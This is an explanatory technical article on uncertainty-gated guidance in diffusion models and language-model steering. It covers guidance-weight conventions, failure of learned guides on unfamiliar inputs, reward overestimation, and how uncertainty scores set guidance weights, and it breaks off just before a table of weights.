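# Uncertainty-gated guidance and the fallback to an unguided model on out-of-distribution inputs

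## What is guidance, and what is left when it is switched off?

Guidance steers a generative model (one that has learned from examples to produce images, text, forecasts or robot movements) without retraining it. While the model generates, a second learned signal, the *guide*, pushes its output towards a wanted property. The guide can be an image classifier, an estimate of how well a robot's plan will turn out, or a direction inside a language model that makes its text more polite. The *guidance weight* is the number that sets how strongly the guide moves the output.

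Guides also learn from data, and they are least reliable on inputs unlike that data. Uncertainty-gated guidance is a precaution against this. The system computes an *uncertainty score*, a number that should rise where the guide is unreliable. A rule called the *gate* then turns the score into a guidance weight. The guide acts while the gate is open, but when the gate is closed, the weight is zero and the system uses the *default model*, which is the same generator with the guide switched off.

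For the most common kind of guidance in image generation, switching guidance off by setting its weight to zero leaves a different default model depending on which of two formulas researchers use. Both formulas have the same name and often use the same letter for the weight.

### One step of a diffusion model

Much of the mathematics of guidance comes from diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it until an image, a sound or a sequence of robot actions remains. To train one, developers add a known amount of noise to a clean example and have a neural network predict the added noise. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, a survey by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that the original design needed 1,000 denoising steps per image. Later samplers need only tens of steps.

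Call the current noisy sample x_t and the slightly cleaner one that comes next x_{t−1}. The network predicts the noise in x_t, a fixed formula turns that prediction into a mean μ, and the next sample is a random draw around the mean:

x_{t−1} = μ(x_t) + √Σ · (fresh noise)

Here Σ is the variance of the step, which sets how far from the mean the draw is likely to land. The mean reflects what the model has learned about where cleaner data lies. Some models learn the variance, and others use a fixed schedule. In the standard schedule that Lu (2026) gives in a textbook on generative models, the variance falls from 0.02 at the noisy end to 0.0001 at the clean end, so the steps go from coarse changes to fine adjustments.

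The predicted noise, when negated and rescaled, also estimates the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data, which is the direction that increases the sample's probability fastest. Guidance works by adding gradients.

Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, but its network predicts a velocity instead of noise. The velocity describes how a sample should move at each point on the way from noise to data. Generation follows these velocities without adding fresh noise, so there is no step variance, and a guide changes the velocity instead of shifting a mean.

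### A classifier as the guide

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, built on earlier work to make classifier guidance practical for large image generators. They train a classifier on noisy images, since it will have to work on half-finished samples. At every denoising step the classifier supplies the log-probability that x_t belongs to the wanted class, and from it the gradient g, which holds one number per pixel value: the rate at which the log-probability rises as that pixel value rises. The guided step is the same random draw around a shifted mean:

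guided mean = μ + s · Σ · g

The guidance weight s scales how far the gradient moves the mean. If a pixel has a gradient of 3, a weight of 1 moves its mean by 0.06 at the noisy end, where the variance is 0.02, and a weight of 10 moves it by 0.6. At the clean end, a weight of 1 moves the mean by only 0.0003 for the same gradient. With s = 0, the step is the ordinary unguided one.

The shift comes from Bayes' rule. The gradient of the log-probability of an image given its class is the sum of the gradient for the image alone, which the diffusion model already estimates, and the gradient of the classifier's log-probability, which the classifier supplies. Over a small enough step, the classifier's log-probability is close to linear, and adding a linear term to the logarithm of a bell curve moves the curve by Σg without changing its width. The approximation becomes exact only in the limit of infinitely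 many tiny steps.

Under Bayes' rule, the weight should be exactly 1, but that did not work well in practice. Dhariwal and Nichol tried it on a generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without the labels. The classifier gave the finished images about a 50% chance of belonging to the intended classes, but they did not look as if they belonged. Image quality also got worse. FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images where lower is better, rose from 26.2 without guidance to 33.0 with a weight of 1. A weight of 10 lowered FID to 12.0 but reduced variety. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of what the generator produces, dropped from 0.63 to 0.44. People therefore tune the weight, and Lu calls any value other than 1 heuristic because the result is no longer the true distribution of images in the class.

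Any function of the sample that has a gradient can replace the classifier's log-probability. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) mentions energy functions and physical objectives as examples. In reward guidance, the function is a reward model, such as one that predicts which images people will prefer. In value guidance, which suits robots, it is a value function V, which estimates the total future reward from a sequence of actions. The shifted mean is then μ + s · Σ · ∇V, and each denoising step moves the planned actions towards a higher predicted total reward.

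In *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) estimate the log-probability gradient a second time, counting high-reward examples more heavily, and use the difference between the two estimates as the reward guide. The guidance weight can be changed without retraining, and setting it to zero leaves the original diffusion model.

What remains when classifier guidance is switched off depends on the underlying generator. Dhariwal and Nichol also guided a class-conditional generator, which takes the label as an input. If a gate switched off the classifier in that case, the remaining model would still use the label.

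### Guidance without a classifier

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) removes the need to train a separate classifier for noisy images. During training, the network receives each image's label, but some of the time a blank replaces it. Blanking the label 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% was worse. The same network thus learns to make both a *conditional* prediction, which uses the label, and an *unconditional* prediction, which uses the blank. For text prompts, the blank is an empty caption, as in the image generator *GLIDE* (2021).

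The difference between the predictions with and without the label replaces the classifier's gradient. By Bayes' rule, this difference provides exactly what a classifier would have contributed, as long as both predictions are accurate. Computing it requires a second pass through the network at every denoising step.

The guidance weight has much the same effect here as it does with a classifier. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 steps, Ho and Salimans measured an FID of 7.27 without guidance, which is a weight of 0 in their convention. FID improved to its best value, 2.43, at a weight of 0.3, but at a weight of 4 it was 21.53, much worse than without guidance.

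### Two meanings of weight zero

Ho and Salimans combine the predictions as

(1 + w) · conditional − w · unconditional

while many later systems use

unconditional + w · (conditional − unconditional)

Suppose that for some pixel the conditional prediction is 1.0 and the unconditional prediction is 0.4.

| Weight w | (1 + w) · conditional − w · unconditional | unconditional + w · (conditional − unconditional) |
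|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Both formulas can produce the same outputs, but w must be one higher in the second to get the same result. In the first, w = 0 gives 1.0, the conditional model's output, and the network still uses the label or prompt. Removing its influence requires w = −1. In the second, w = 0 gives 0.4 and the label has no influence, while w = 1 gives the conditional model's output.

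This difference determines what a gate falls back to. Suppose an input is strange because of its prompt. If the gate drives the weight to zero in the first formula, the model stops exaggerating the prompt, but the output still depends on it. In the second formula, a zero weight removes the prompt's influence entirely, so an image generator acts as if the caption were empty and can produce a picture of anything. The two fallbacks also differ in quality. Without guidance, Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional ImageNet model had an FID of 26.2, while their class-conditional model had an FID of 10.9.

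The literature does not name the two models consistently. Ho and Salimans label their w = 0 results "non-guided", although those come from the conditional model. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses the second formula and calls a weight of 1 "unguided", which also means the conditional model. The paper on Google's image generator Imagen, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), states that w = 1 disables classifier-free guidance, which again leaves the conditional model. Lu, however, reserves "unguided" for the model without the label.

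Mixing up the formulas can spoil results. *Guided Unconditional and Conditional Generative Models for Super-Resolution and Inference* (2025), a study of simulated turbulence, cites Ho and Salimans but uses w = 0 for the unconditional model. Its error was smallest at w = 1.25, and from about w = 2 the generated flow fields showed spurious fine detail. Putting 1.25 into the original formula would be equivalent to using 2.25 in the study's formula, which is in the range that produced spurious detail.

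The same problem occurs in software. Hugging Face's *Guiders*, a documentation page for the widely used Diffusers library, gives both formulas and describes a setting that switches between them, with the second as the default. Another setting disables guidance and "uses only conditional predictions". Under the default formula, setting the weight to zero therefore leaves a different model than disabling guidance does.

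Sometimes there is no unconditional model to fall back to. To speed up generation, developers can train a single network to reproduce the guided result in one pass, which Mao and colleagues list as guided distillation. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) describes a network that takes the guidance weight as an input and can be trained without the blank label. A gate on such a network can lower the weight only within the range covered in training.

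### Steering a language model

Language models have their own form of guidance, activation steering. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer the text becomes a long list of numbers, the activations h. Steering adds a vector v to them while the model is running:

h becomes h + α · v

The vector is the guide and α is the guidance weight. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026), which compares steering with other ways of adapting a model, describes the usual method as picking a concept, computing a direction for it, and adding that direction at chosen layers. The simplest methods run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. Averaging over many contrasting examples gives a more robust vector. Other methods learn the vector by optimization.

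Here α = 0 can only mean that the activations are left unchanged. Ostermann and colleagues count this among steering's advantages, since an operator can remove the intervention at once without changing the model's weights. The default model is the language model with its existing training and its prompt. If the prompt asks for politeness, that request still applies after the steering vector is removed.

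Steering with a simple vector of this kind also differs from classifier guidance because the vector is the same for every input, while a classifier's gradient changes with every sample. Only a smaller α would weaken the push on a question that has little in common with the prompts used to compute the vector.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Only some kinds of uncertainty about the guide should lower its weight. More training data would reduce *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of such data, but not *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing predicted.

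Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish huskies from wolves. If a photograph is so blurred that half of all photographs like it show a husky and half show a wolf, the correct probability for each is 50%, and a million more examples wouldn't change that. The classifier may also output 50% for a photograph of a fox. But if its training data contained no foxes, that 50% isn't based on similar examples, and training on labelled foxes would change it.

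A gate should respond mainly to epistemic uncertainty. The guide is working correctly on the blurred photograph, and its gradient may still help turn an ambiguous sample into a clear husky, but on the fox the gradient could point in any direction. A gate based only on how close the classifier's output is to 50% would treat the two cases alike.

### Unfamiliar to which model?

An input is *out-of-distribution*, or unfamiliar, when it is unlike the training data. A guided system has at least two components, the guide and the default model, and they are often trained on different data, so we need to specify which component an input is unfamiliar to.

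The guide has usually been trained on less data than the model it guides. A classifier needs labelled examples, while a generator can also learn from the far more plentiful unlabelled ones. Dhariwal and Nichol saw this as an opportunity to train a powerful generator on a large unlabelled collection and improve it later with a classifier. Lu adds that a classifier is poorly suited to new categories because its list of labels is finite. The gap can be very large with steering, since a vector may be derived from a handful of prompts while the language model was trained on a vast body of text.

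An input can be unlike the guide's training data but similar to the default model's. Suppose a robot's default model learned to handle objects from thousands of hours of recordings, while its value function was trained on a few hundred attempts with mugs, each labeled a success or failure. A bowl is unlike the examples used to train the value function, but it is ordinary for the default model. Falling back makes sense here because the system drops guidance that there is no reason to trust and keeps a competent generator.

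The reasoning fails if neither the guide nor the unguided model was trained on anything like the bowl, because the fallback is then out of distribution too. It can also fail when the guide is better suited to the input. A guide trained on medical scans may model a scan more accurately than the general image generator it steers, and closing the gate would then remove the more accurate model.

The size of the gap depends on the set-up. In Dhariwal and Nichol's experiments, the classifier and the generator were both trained on ImageNet, so their coverage differed little. In classifier-free guidance, one network trained on one set of images makes both predictions, but the unconditional prediction gets the smaller share of training, perhaps a tenth or a fifth. The unconditional model never receives the prompt, so however strange the prompt is, only the half-finished image can be unfamiliar to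 it.

### The basic loop

A gated system puts these parts together in three steps:

1. Score the input. The system computes an uncertainty score for the prompt, the robot's camera view or the half-finished sample, and the score should reflect how unfamiliar that input is to the guide.
2. Set the weight. The gate turns a low score into the full guidance weight and a high score into a small weight or zero.
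3. Generate. The generator produces its output, or its next denoising step, with the guide at that weight.

Take the earlier predictions, 1.0 and 0.4, and the formula that starts from the unconditional model. On a familiar input, a gate might allow a weight of 2, which gives 1.6. On a less familiar input it might cut the weight to 0.5, which gives 0.7, and on a very unfamiliar one it would close, which gives 0.4. Some systems run the loop once per input. Others repeat it at every denoising step, because the sample changes as noise is removed, and the score may change with it. A few guides, such as those that use Gaussian processes, need no separate gate. Gaussian processes are a statistical method whose predictions return to a preset average far from the data.

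The loop can go wrong in two ways. In a *false opening*, the uncertainty score is low even though the guide is unreliable, and the guide pushes the output in the wrong direction. In a *false closing*, the score is high even though the guide would have helped, and the system goes without useful guidance. Moving the gate's threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, so developers usually choose the threshold using a *calibration set*, a collection of inputs held out of training.

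## Why does a learned guide mislead on unfamiliar inputs?

A learned guide misleads on unfamiliar inputs because it still steers the model outside the range of its training data. A neural network returns a score for any input, and that score has a gradient even where no training example supports it.

Suppose a generator invents lemonade recipes, and a guide predicts people's ratings of them from the amount of sugar. The guide was trained on recipes with zero to four spoonfuls, where each extra spoonful added one point to the rating. It fits a straight line to these ratings, so its gradient is 1 everywhere, including at eight spoonfuls, where people would probably hate the drink. The default model's recipes follow a bell curve around two spoonfuls with a variance of 1. Guidance shifts the centre by weight times variance times gradient, so a weight of 1 moves it to three spoonfuls, which is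 within the training data. A weight of 6 moves it to eight, where the guide predicts a rating four points higher than any it was trained on.

Guidance also makes the guide's errors matter more than in ordinary prediction. On inputs picked at random, a guide will score some too high and others too low. Guided sampling moves towards high scores, so it tends to reach inputs that the guide scores too high. This is *reward overestimation*, and when a system gets high scores this way while its outputs get worse, researchers call it *reward hacking*. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) gives an example from image generation. A method followed the gradient of a model of human preferences for up to 30 steps, and the images gradually acquired unnatural fine-grained noise, a kind of detail to which such reward models are very sensitive.

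Access to a reward's gradients may make reward hacking easier, but it isn't necessary. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier hypothesis that methods with direct access to these gradients are more prone to reward hacking. Its own experiments used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need them, and still produced unrealistic, artifact-heavy images under a wide range of rewards.

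### Half-finished samples

A guide can receive unfamiliar inputs even when the request is ordinary, because it has to score samples that still contain noise. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy samples, but many available classifiers and reward models were trained only on clean data. To use these models, *training-free guidance* removes all the predicted noise at once at each step and gives the guide the resulting estimate of the finished sample. This estimate, computed with Tweedie's formula, is the average of all the clean samples that the noisy one could have come from. Early in generation, those clean samples can be very different from each other, and the average of several molecules may not be a possible molecule.

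The guide in *DynaGuide* scores a robot's planned actions while a diffusion model is still denoising them. Du and Song (2025) added noise to half of the actions in the guide's training data. When they trained it without this noise, it was much worse at steering the robot.

Strong guidance can also make the default model unreliable by moving the half-finished sample away from the kind of samples that model learned to denoise. The next noise prediction is then worse, and the errors compound over the remaining steps.

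### Overestimated rewards in molecule design

In *Stein Diffusion Guidance*, Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2026) applied training-free guidance to a generator of drug-like molecules. They trained the guide on clean molecules from the same collection as the generator, to predict a score that combined how easy a molecule is to make with docking software's estimate of how well it binds to a chosen protein. A generated molecule counted as a hit if it was new, drug-like and easy to make, and its docking score was better than the median for compounds known to act on the protein.

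The table gives the percentage of hits among 3,000 generated molecules, averaged over three runs. The default model is the generator without any guide.

| Target protein | Default model | Guide, uncorrected | Guide, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor VII | 0.37 | 0.30 | 1.16 |
| 5-HT1B | 4.67 | 0.03 | 22.69 |
| JAK2 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 9.17 |
| PARP1 | 1.93 | 0.67 | 8.78 |

The uncorrected guide did worse than no guide on all four proteins. Its predicted rewards were inflated, and many of the molecules were unrealistic and hard to make. The guide was meant partly to improve docking, but for JAK2, even the best 5% of the new molecules had an average docking score of −5.9, compared with −8.9 for the default model (lower is better).

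The guide may not be the only cause of the problem, because the uncorrected system also had a term that pushed samples towards rare molecules. Nguyen and colleagues left that term out of their image experiments, where the correction made less difference. When they guided a generator towards a requested class, the correction raised the share of images in that class from 48.2% to 54.0%, but FID worsened from 89.5 to 105.4.

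The correction improves the guide's inputs without changing the guide. Before the guide scores a batch of estimated finished samples, the correction moves them towards regions where the generator assigns higher probability, while keeping them apart from one another. This raised the hit rate on 5-HT1B from 0.03% to 22.69%.

### Robots in unfamiliar situations

Du and Song compared using a separate guide with building the goal into the robot's policy, the model that turns observations into actions. In their simulator, a robot arm can open a drawer, flip a switch or push cubes around a desk. The default model is a diffusion policy that does any of these more or less at random. The guide is a dynamics model, which predicts how the scene will look after a planned series of actions. Its gradient moves the plan towards outcomes that resemble a set of 20 goal images. The alternative was a goal-conditioned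 policy, a single network trained to take a goal image as an extra input.

When the goal images came from successful attempts, the goal-conditioned policy was nearly perfect on the desk's fixed parts, while DynaGuide succeeded 70% of the time. Du and Song then made the goal images worse by putting the drawer or switch in the wanted position but placing the arm and everything else at random. The goal-conditioned policy's average success fell below 10%. DynaGuide, which uses a dynamics model for guidance, did 5.4 times as well on average and still produced the wanted behaviour more often than the default model.

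The difference comes from where the unfamiliar image enters the system. In the goal-conditioned policy, it goes directly into the network that controls the arm. In DynaGuide, the default model never receives it, and the dynamics model's inputs remain familiar. Only the comparison between predicted and desired outcomes becomes less accurate, and combining 20 goal images cancels some of the noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping the guide separate, but it doesn't show how a guide performs on inputs unlike its training data.

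An, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* by starting simulated robot arms in positions outside the training data. In three of the seven tasks, they changed each joint angle at random, typically by about 6 degrees. The guide was a world model, which predicts the result of an action, as a dynamics model does. The guide pushed plans towards states found in expert demonstrations. The guide had learned from the same demonstrations as the default policy, so the new positions were unfamiliar to both.

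The default policy succeeded 40% of the time on average, standard guidance 43% and a corrected guide 52%. Standard guidance helped on five tasks and hurt on two. Success at hanging up a tool fell from 27% to 22%, and success at arranging a mug and a pudding fell from 26% to 21%. The second drop is about two attempts out of 42, so it could easily be chance.

These results also show roughly what a gate could have achieved. If a gate had been set in advance to close on only the two tasks where the standard guide didn't help, the average would have been 44%, only one point better than leaving the guide on and eight points worse than correcting it. A gate that opened and closed within a task might have done better. But on most of these tasks the standard guide helped too little, and switching it off doesn't fix that.

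After the robot acts, the corrected guide compares the new observation with the world model's prediction and uses the accumulated error to adjust the next prediction. But an accurate prediction is of limited use if the guide then compares the wrong features. On a task called Square, the correction reduced prediction error by 73%, yet success was 40%, the same as with standard guidance. Success reached 46% only when An and colleagues also gave more weight to features that the robot's actions can change, and less to things like lighting and background.

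On real robots with unusual starting positions, the full method moved a peach into a box in 80% of attempts, compared with 40% for the default policy, and opened a drawer in 70%, compared with 20%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, and these results don't compare the method with standard guidance.

### Reward hacking with a correct reward

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) proved in *Are we really tilting?* that guidance can overshoot even when the reward is exactly right for every possible input. They attribute this to practical systems estimating the guidance badly, so the guide's lack of training data, the main suspected cause so far, may not be the only one.

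In theory, reward guidance should draw samples from the default model's distribution after multiplying each output's probability by e^{λr}, where r is the reward and λ is the guidance weight, and rescaling so that the total is 1. To do this exactly, each step needs the following quantity for the half-finished sample x:

h(x) = the average of e^{λr} over all the finished samples that x could become

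The guide's push is the gradient of log h(x), where h(x) is an average over possible finished outputs. Computing that average exactly is usually impossible, so practical systems approximate it by averaging over k sampled guesses at the finished output, and k is often small.

Suppose the default model produces numbers centred on 0 with a variance of 1, the reward is −(x − 10)², which is highest at 10, and λ = 1. Exact guidance would give numbers centred on 6.7 with a variance of 0.33, a compromise between the default model and the reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas give a centre of 10.8 and a variance of 0.14 for guidance with one guess per step. The samples overshoot the best value and lose most of their variety, even though the example involves no unfamiliar inputs. Extra guesses help very slowly, because the result with k guesses can differ from the one-guess result by at most a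 constant times √(log k).

The overshoot comes from treating a guess about the finished sample as if it were certain. Early in generation, the sample could still end up in many places, and exact guidance pushes more gently because of this. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore replace the constant weight λ with

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λv_t)

where v_t is the variance of the finished sample given the half-finished one at time t. In the example, v_t falls from 1 to 0 during generation, so the weight rises from 1/3 to 1. For a round bell curve this gives exactly the right result. It resembles a gate because uncertainty lowers the weight, but the weight follows the same schedule for every input, and v_t doesn't measure whether the guide is reliable.

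They also tried this on FLUX.1, a large image generator, with a "blueness" reward: the average amount of blue in the image minus the red and green. This reward is a simple formula with no training data, so no image can be unfamiliar to it. Ordinary guidance produced flat blue pictures that lost the artist or the candles in the prompt. Damped guidance still made the pictures very blue but kept the artist and the warm candlelight. The evidence from FLUX.1 is mostly examples like these, and the exact results cover only bell curves and mixtures of them.

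Estimated guidance can also fail to find good outputs that are far away. Suppose the default model produces two equally common clusters of outputs, and the reward is higher in one but flat within each. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so half of the samples still end up in the worse cluster. Generating four samples and keeping the one with the highest reward reduces that share to one in 16. But if the reward is learned, this selection can favour outputs whose reward is overestimated. Pessimistic best-of-N selection addresses this problem in language models.

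Both explanations are probably partly right, and the molecule results fit either one. The uncorrected system relied on a single estimate of each finished molecule. The correction improved that estimate and also moved the guide's inputs closer to its training data.

Changing a gate's threshold won't help when guidance overshoots on a familiar input because of poor estimation. The uncertainty score is correct in this case, and the gate should let the guidance through. Developers can check for this problem by running the guide at full weight on familiar inputs. If the outputs lose variety or ignore parts of the request, the guidance weight or the estimate needs fixing before anyone adds a gate.

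### Repairing the guide or constraining the sampler

Repairing a guide keeps its help available on inputs where a gate would discard it. One way is to train the guide on noisy samples, but then an existing classifier can't be used as it is. Another is to collect more data, which may not help much if the data comes from the wrong situations. An and colleagues retrained their world model with 100 to 270 extra robot attempts per task, along with more expert demonstrations for some tasks, and average success rose only from 43% to 45%. The extra attempts all began from ordinary starting positions. Context-Guided Diffusion instead changes the guide's training so that its influence fades on inputs far from the training data.

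Feedback from real observations adds comparatively little computing time. For each batch of 15 actions, the default policy took about 484 milliseconds, guidance added 525 and the feedback correction added 15. But this correction works only when the system can observe the true outcome of each action, which an image generator can't do between denoising steps.

The other approach constrains the sampler to stay closer to what the default model would produce. Nguyen and colleagues' correction increased running time by 85% for molecules and 36% for images. Du and Song repeated each denoising step four times to keep strong guidance stable. The damped weight needs no extra computation, but it requires tuning an estimate of how spread out the data is.

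Developers can also constrain the generator while training it on a reward, by penalizing it for moving away from the original model. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that this penalty slows the growth of the reward. Training on several rewards at once delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but it could still dominate with enough training, so stopping early remained necessary. A constraint that applies everywhere also weakens the guide on inputs where it is right. A gate can avoid this if its uncertainty score is good enough to leave the guide at full weight on those inputs.

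## How does an uncertainty score set the guidance weight?

In the simplest gates, the guidance weight falls from a maximum to zero as the uncertainty score rises. *Pattern-Guided Diffusion Models* (Lin, Si and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting system with a gate of this kind and gives a formula for each of its parts.

The PGDM system forecasts the next steps in a series of measurements, such as a patient's eye tests or a dancer's movements. These data tend to contain recurring patterns. Eye diseases damage vision in a few typical ways because of the eye's anatomy, and dancers return to similar poses. The guide predicts which mix of known patterns will come next, and a diffusion model uses that prediction while it generates the forecast.

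### Measuring distance from known patterns

PGDM finds its patterns with archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994. It picks out a small number of extreme patterns, the *archetypes*, and describes every data point as a weighted mix of them. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Each archetype is a mix of real data points, so it looks like real data.

Suppose an eye test measures sensitivity to light at only two places, in decibels relative to normal vision. The three archetypes are normal vision (0, 0), loss at the first place (−30, 0) and loss at the second place (0, −30). A result of (−15, −10) is an exact mix of one half loss at the first place, one third loss at the second place and one sixth normal vision. The possible mixes fill the triangle between the archetypes. A result of (−30, −30), which is severe loss at both places, falls outside the triangle. The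 reconstruction error is its distance from the closest mix, (−15, −15), which is about 21 decibels.

The uncertainty score is the average reconstruction error over the recent measurements:

u = (1/T) · Σ ‖x_t − x̂_t‖

Here x_t is the measurement at time t, x̂_t is the closest mix of archetypes, and T is the number of past measurements.

The guide uses the same mixes of archetypes. It converts the past measurements into mixing weights, a small neural network predicts the future weights, and the guide converts these back into a predicted measurement. The guide can only predict mixes of archetypes, so its prediction must be wrong for a patient whose next result falls outside the triangle. Lin and colleagues prove that the guide's error is at least the reconstruction error of the future measurements minus the error of the network that predicts the weights.

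Under this bound, a large reconstruction error means that the guide must be inaccurate if the network predicts the weights well. The guide can still be inaccurate when the error is small, because the network may predict the wrong mix. The bound also concerns future measurements, while the gate can use only past ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a poor substitute if the data change quickly between the two.

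The score can also miss gaps in the training data. It approximates the distance to the data's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training example. If all the patients in the training data were close to one of the three archetypes, a patient at (−10, −10) would be unlike any of them, but the score would still be zero and the gate would open fully, because that point is an equal mix of the archetypes. Ordinary data can also have a score above zero, because a few archetypes can't capture every detail. The real eye tests have 52 measurements each, and PGDM describes them with 13 archetypes.

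### The formula for the weight

The gate needs two settings, a maximum weight w_max and a maximum tolerable uncertainty γ:

w = w_max · max(0, 1 − u/γ)

The guidance weight decreases linearly from w_max when the uncertainty score is zero to 0 when the score reaches γ, and remains 0 for higher scores. PGDM sets the weight once per forecast and uses it at every denoising step.

Whether a weight of zero really removes the pattern depends on how the system uses the weight. At each denoising step, PGDM combines two predictions of the noise:

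w · (prediction with the pattern) + (1 − w) · (prediction without the pattern)

This formula is a rearrangement of the one that starts from the unconditional model. When w = 0, only the prediction without the pattern remains. That prediction still uses the past measurements, so the default model is an ordinary diffusion forecaster.

The pattern can also affect the output after the last denoising step, when PGDM mixes the guide's raw prediction into the forecast. The prediction's share of the mix has its own maximum and also shrinks to zero when the score reaches γ, so above γ the pattern has no influence through either guidance or mixing. Setting only w_max to zero wouldn't guarantee this, because the raw prediction could still enter the forecast.

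The default model learned from the same data as the guide, so a series of measurements that is out-of-distribution for one may be out-of-distribution for both.

### What PGDM's experiments measured

Lin and colleagues tested PGDM on two datasets. The first has eye tests from 3,871 patients, and the task is to predict the next test from the previous three. The second has motion recordings of ten dance styles, and the task is to predict the next five frames from the previous three. The table shows the average error for the eye tests, in decibels, and for three of the dance styles, on a scale where body positions run from 0 to 100. The last column shows the largest share of the raw pattern that the system could mix into its final forecast.

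| Data | Default model | Guide's pattern alone | Full system | Largest share of raw pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tests | 3.75 | 3.16 | 2.96 | 100% |
| Break dancing | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 20% |
| Krump | 0.77 | 1.77 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Street jazz | 0.52 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0% |

On the eye tests, the predicted pattern alone was more accurate than the default model, and the system could use it as the whole forecast. Much of the improvement probably came from mixing the pattern into the final forecast, since raising the maximum guidance weight from 1 to 5 barely changed the error. Krump and street jazz are better evidence for guidance because their forecasts included no raw pattern. Guidance reduced the error by about 9% on krump and 7% on street jazz, even though the pattern alone had more than twice the default model's error.

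Too much guidance increased the error. On break dancing, the error was 0.38 at a maximum weight of 1 and 0.44 at a maximum weight of 5, which is higher than with no guidance.

The largest improvement Lin and colleagues report, 41% on the eye tests, comes from another version of the model, which they selected because guidance helped it most. Guidance cut its error from 5.20 to 3.08, but without guidance it was less accurate than three of the four existing forecasters in the comparison. None of the four uses patterns, and the best of them, CSDI, had an error of 3.19. PGDM was also weaker at predicting the range of likely results. On the eye tests, its more accurate version scored 0.78 on a measure of this, where lower is better, compared with 0.66 for CSDI and 0.75 for TimeGrad.

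Two further experiments removed parts of the system. When PGDM assumed the current pattern would continue, instead of predicting the next one, its forecasts got worse, especially where patterns changed quickly. When a constant weight replaced the gate, the error rose on the eye tests and most dance styles but stayed about the same on ballet jazz and wack. Lin and colleagues suggest that these two styles had fewer new patterns in the test data.

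The training and test data came from the same collections, and no experiment used deliberately unfamiliar inputs, such as a dance style left out of training. The results show that the system works on fairly ordinary data, but not how well the gate protects it on unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues expect less benefit when patterns are new. If the gate closes fully, the system can do no better than its default model.

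### The shape of the gate

A straight line is one of several ways to map the score to the weight. Suppose the maximum weight is 2 and the tolerance is 0.5. A *hard threshold* gives full guidance below the tolerance and none above it. A *linear ramp*, as in PGDM, lowers the weight steadily as the score rises. A *logistic gate* lowers it along an S-shaped curve, here 2 / (1 + e^{10(u − 0.5)}), where u is the uncertainty score. At the tolerance, this weight is 1, half the maximum.

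| Uncertainty score | Hard threshold | Linear ramp | Logistic gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.46 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

The hard threshold is simple and needs only one cut-off, but it treats inputs with nearly identical scores very differently. An input with a score of 0.49 gets a weight of 2, while one with a score of 0.51 gets no guidance. If the system recomputes a noisy score at every denoising step, the guide may switch on and off repeatedly while generating a single output.

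The linear ramp avoids the jump but weakens the guide even on familiar inputs. At a score of 0.1, the weight is already a fifth lower. Few real inputs have a score of exactly zero, so the system rarely uses its maximum weight. Developers who compare a ramp with a constant weight therefore need to look at the weights the ramp produces, not just its maximum.

The logistic gate keeps nearly full guidance on familiar inputs and changes the weight smoothly near the tolerance. But the weight never reaches zero, and at a score of 0.6 more than a quarter of the guidance remains. If the guide could do serious harm, the gate also needs a cut-off that sets small weights to zero. A steeper curve also reduces the remaining guidance but makes the gate more like a hard threshold.

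A gate's maximum weight determines what it removes first. In PGDM's formula, weights above 1 exaggerate the pattern's influence, and the ramp in the table falls to 1 at a score of 0.25. The gate only reduces the exaggeration until the score reaches 0.25, then starts to remove the pattern itself. For most dance styles, Lin and colleagues got the best results with a maximum of 1, so the gate only moved between the predictions with and without the pattern.

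The best of these shapes depends on how well the score predicts the guide's errors. A hard threshold loses little if the score cleanly separates reliable from unreliable guidance. If the score is only loosely related to the guide's errors, a gradual change in weight limits the damage from each mistake.

### A weight that also depends on time

*Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling* (Neumeier, Roßberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to predict how a car will move on a motorway. The system observes up to nine vehicles for three seconds and generates possible paths for one of them over the next five seconds. An encoder turns the traffic scene into a latent vector, a list of numbers that summarizes it, and assigns the scene to the nearest of a fixed set of categories. The diffusion model receives only the category, and classifier-free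 guidance strengthens the category's influence.

The uncertainty score δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the scene's latent vector and the centre of its category. This distance takes into account how widely the category's training scenes spread in each direction, so a scene gets a high score if it differs from the centre in a way that other scenes in its category rarely do. The distances also grow with the number of dimensions in the latent vector. In a bell-shaped cluster with 100 dimensions, a typical member is about 10 from the centre, so a tolerance means little until developers compare it with the scores of ordinary scenes.

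The gate first lowers the maximum weight with a linear ramp that reaches zero at δ = 50:

w_max(δ) = 1 − min(δ, 50)/50

It then changes the weight over the course of generation:

w = 0.1 + (w_max(δ) − 0.1) · (1 − cos(πt/T))/2

Generation runs from t = T to t = 0, and the formulas give the following weights:

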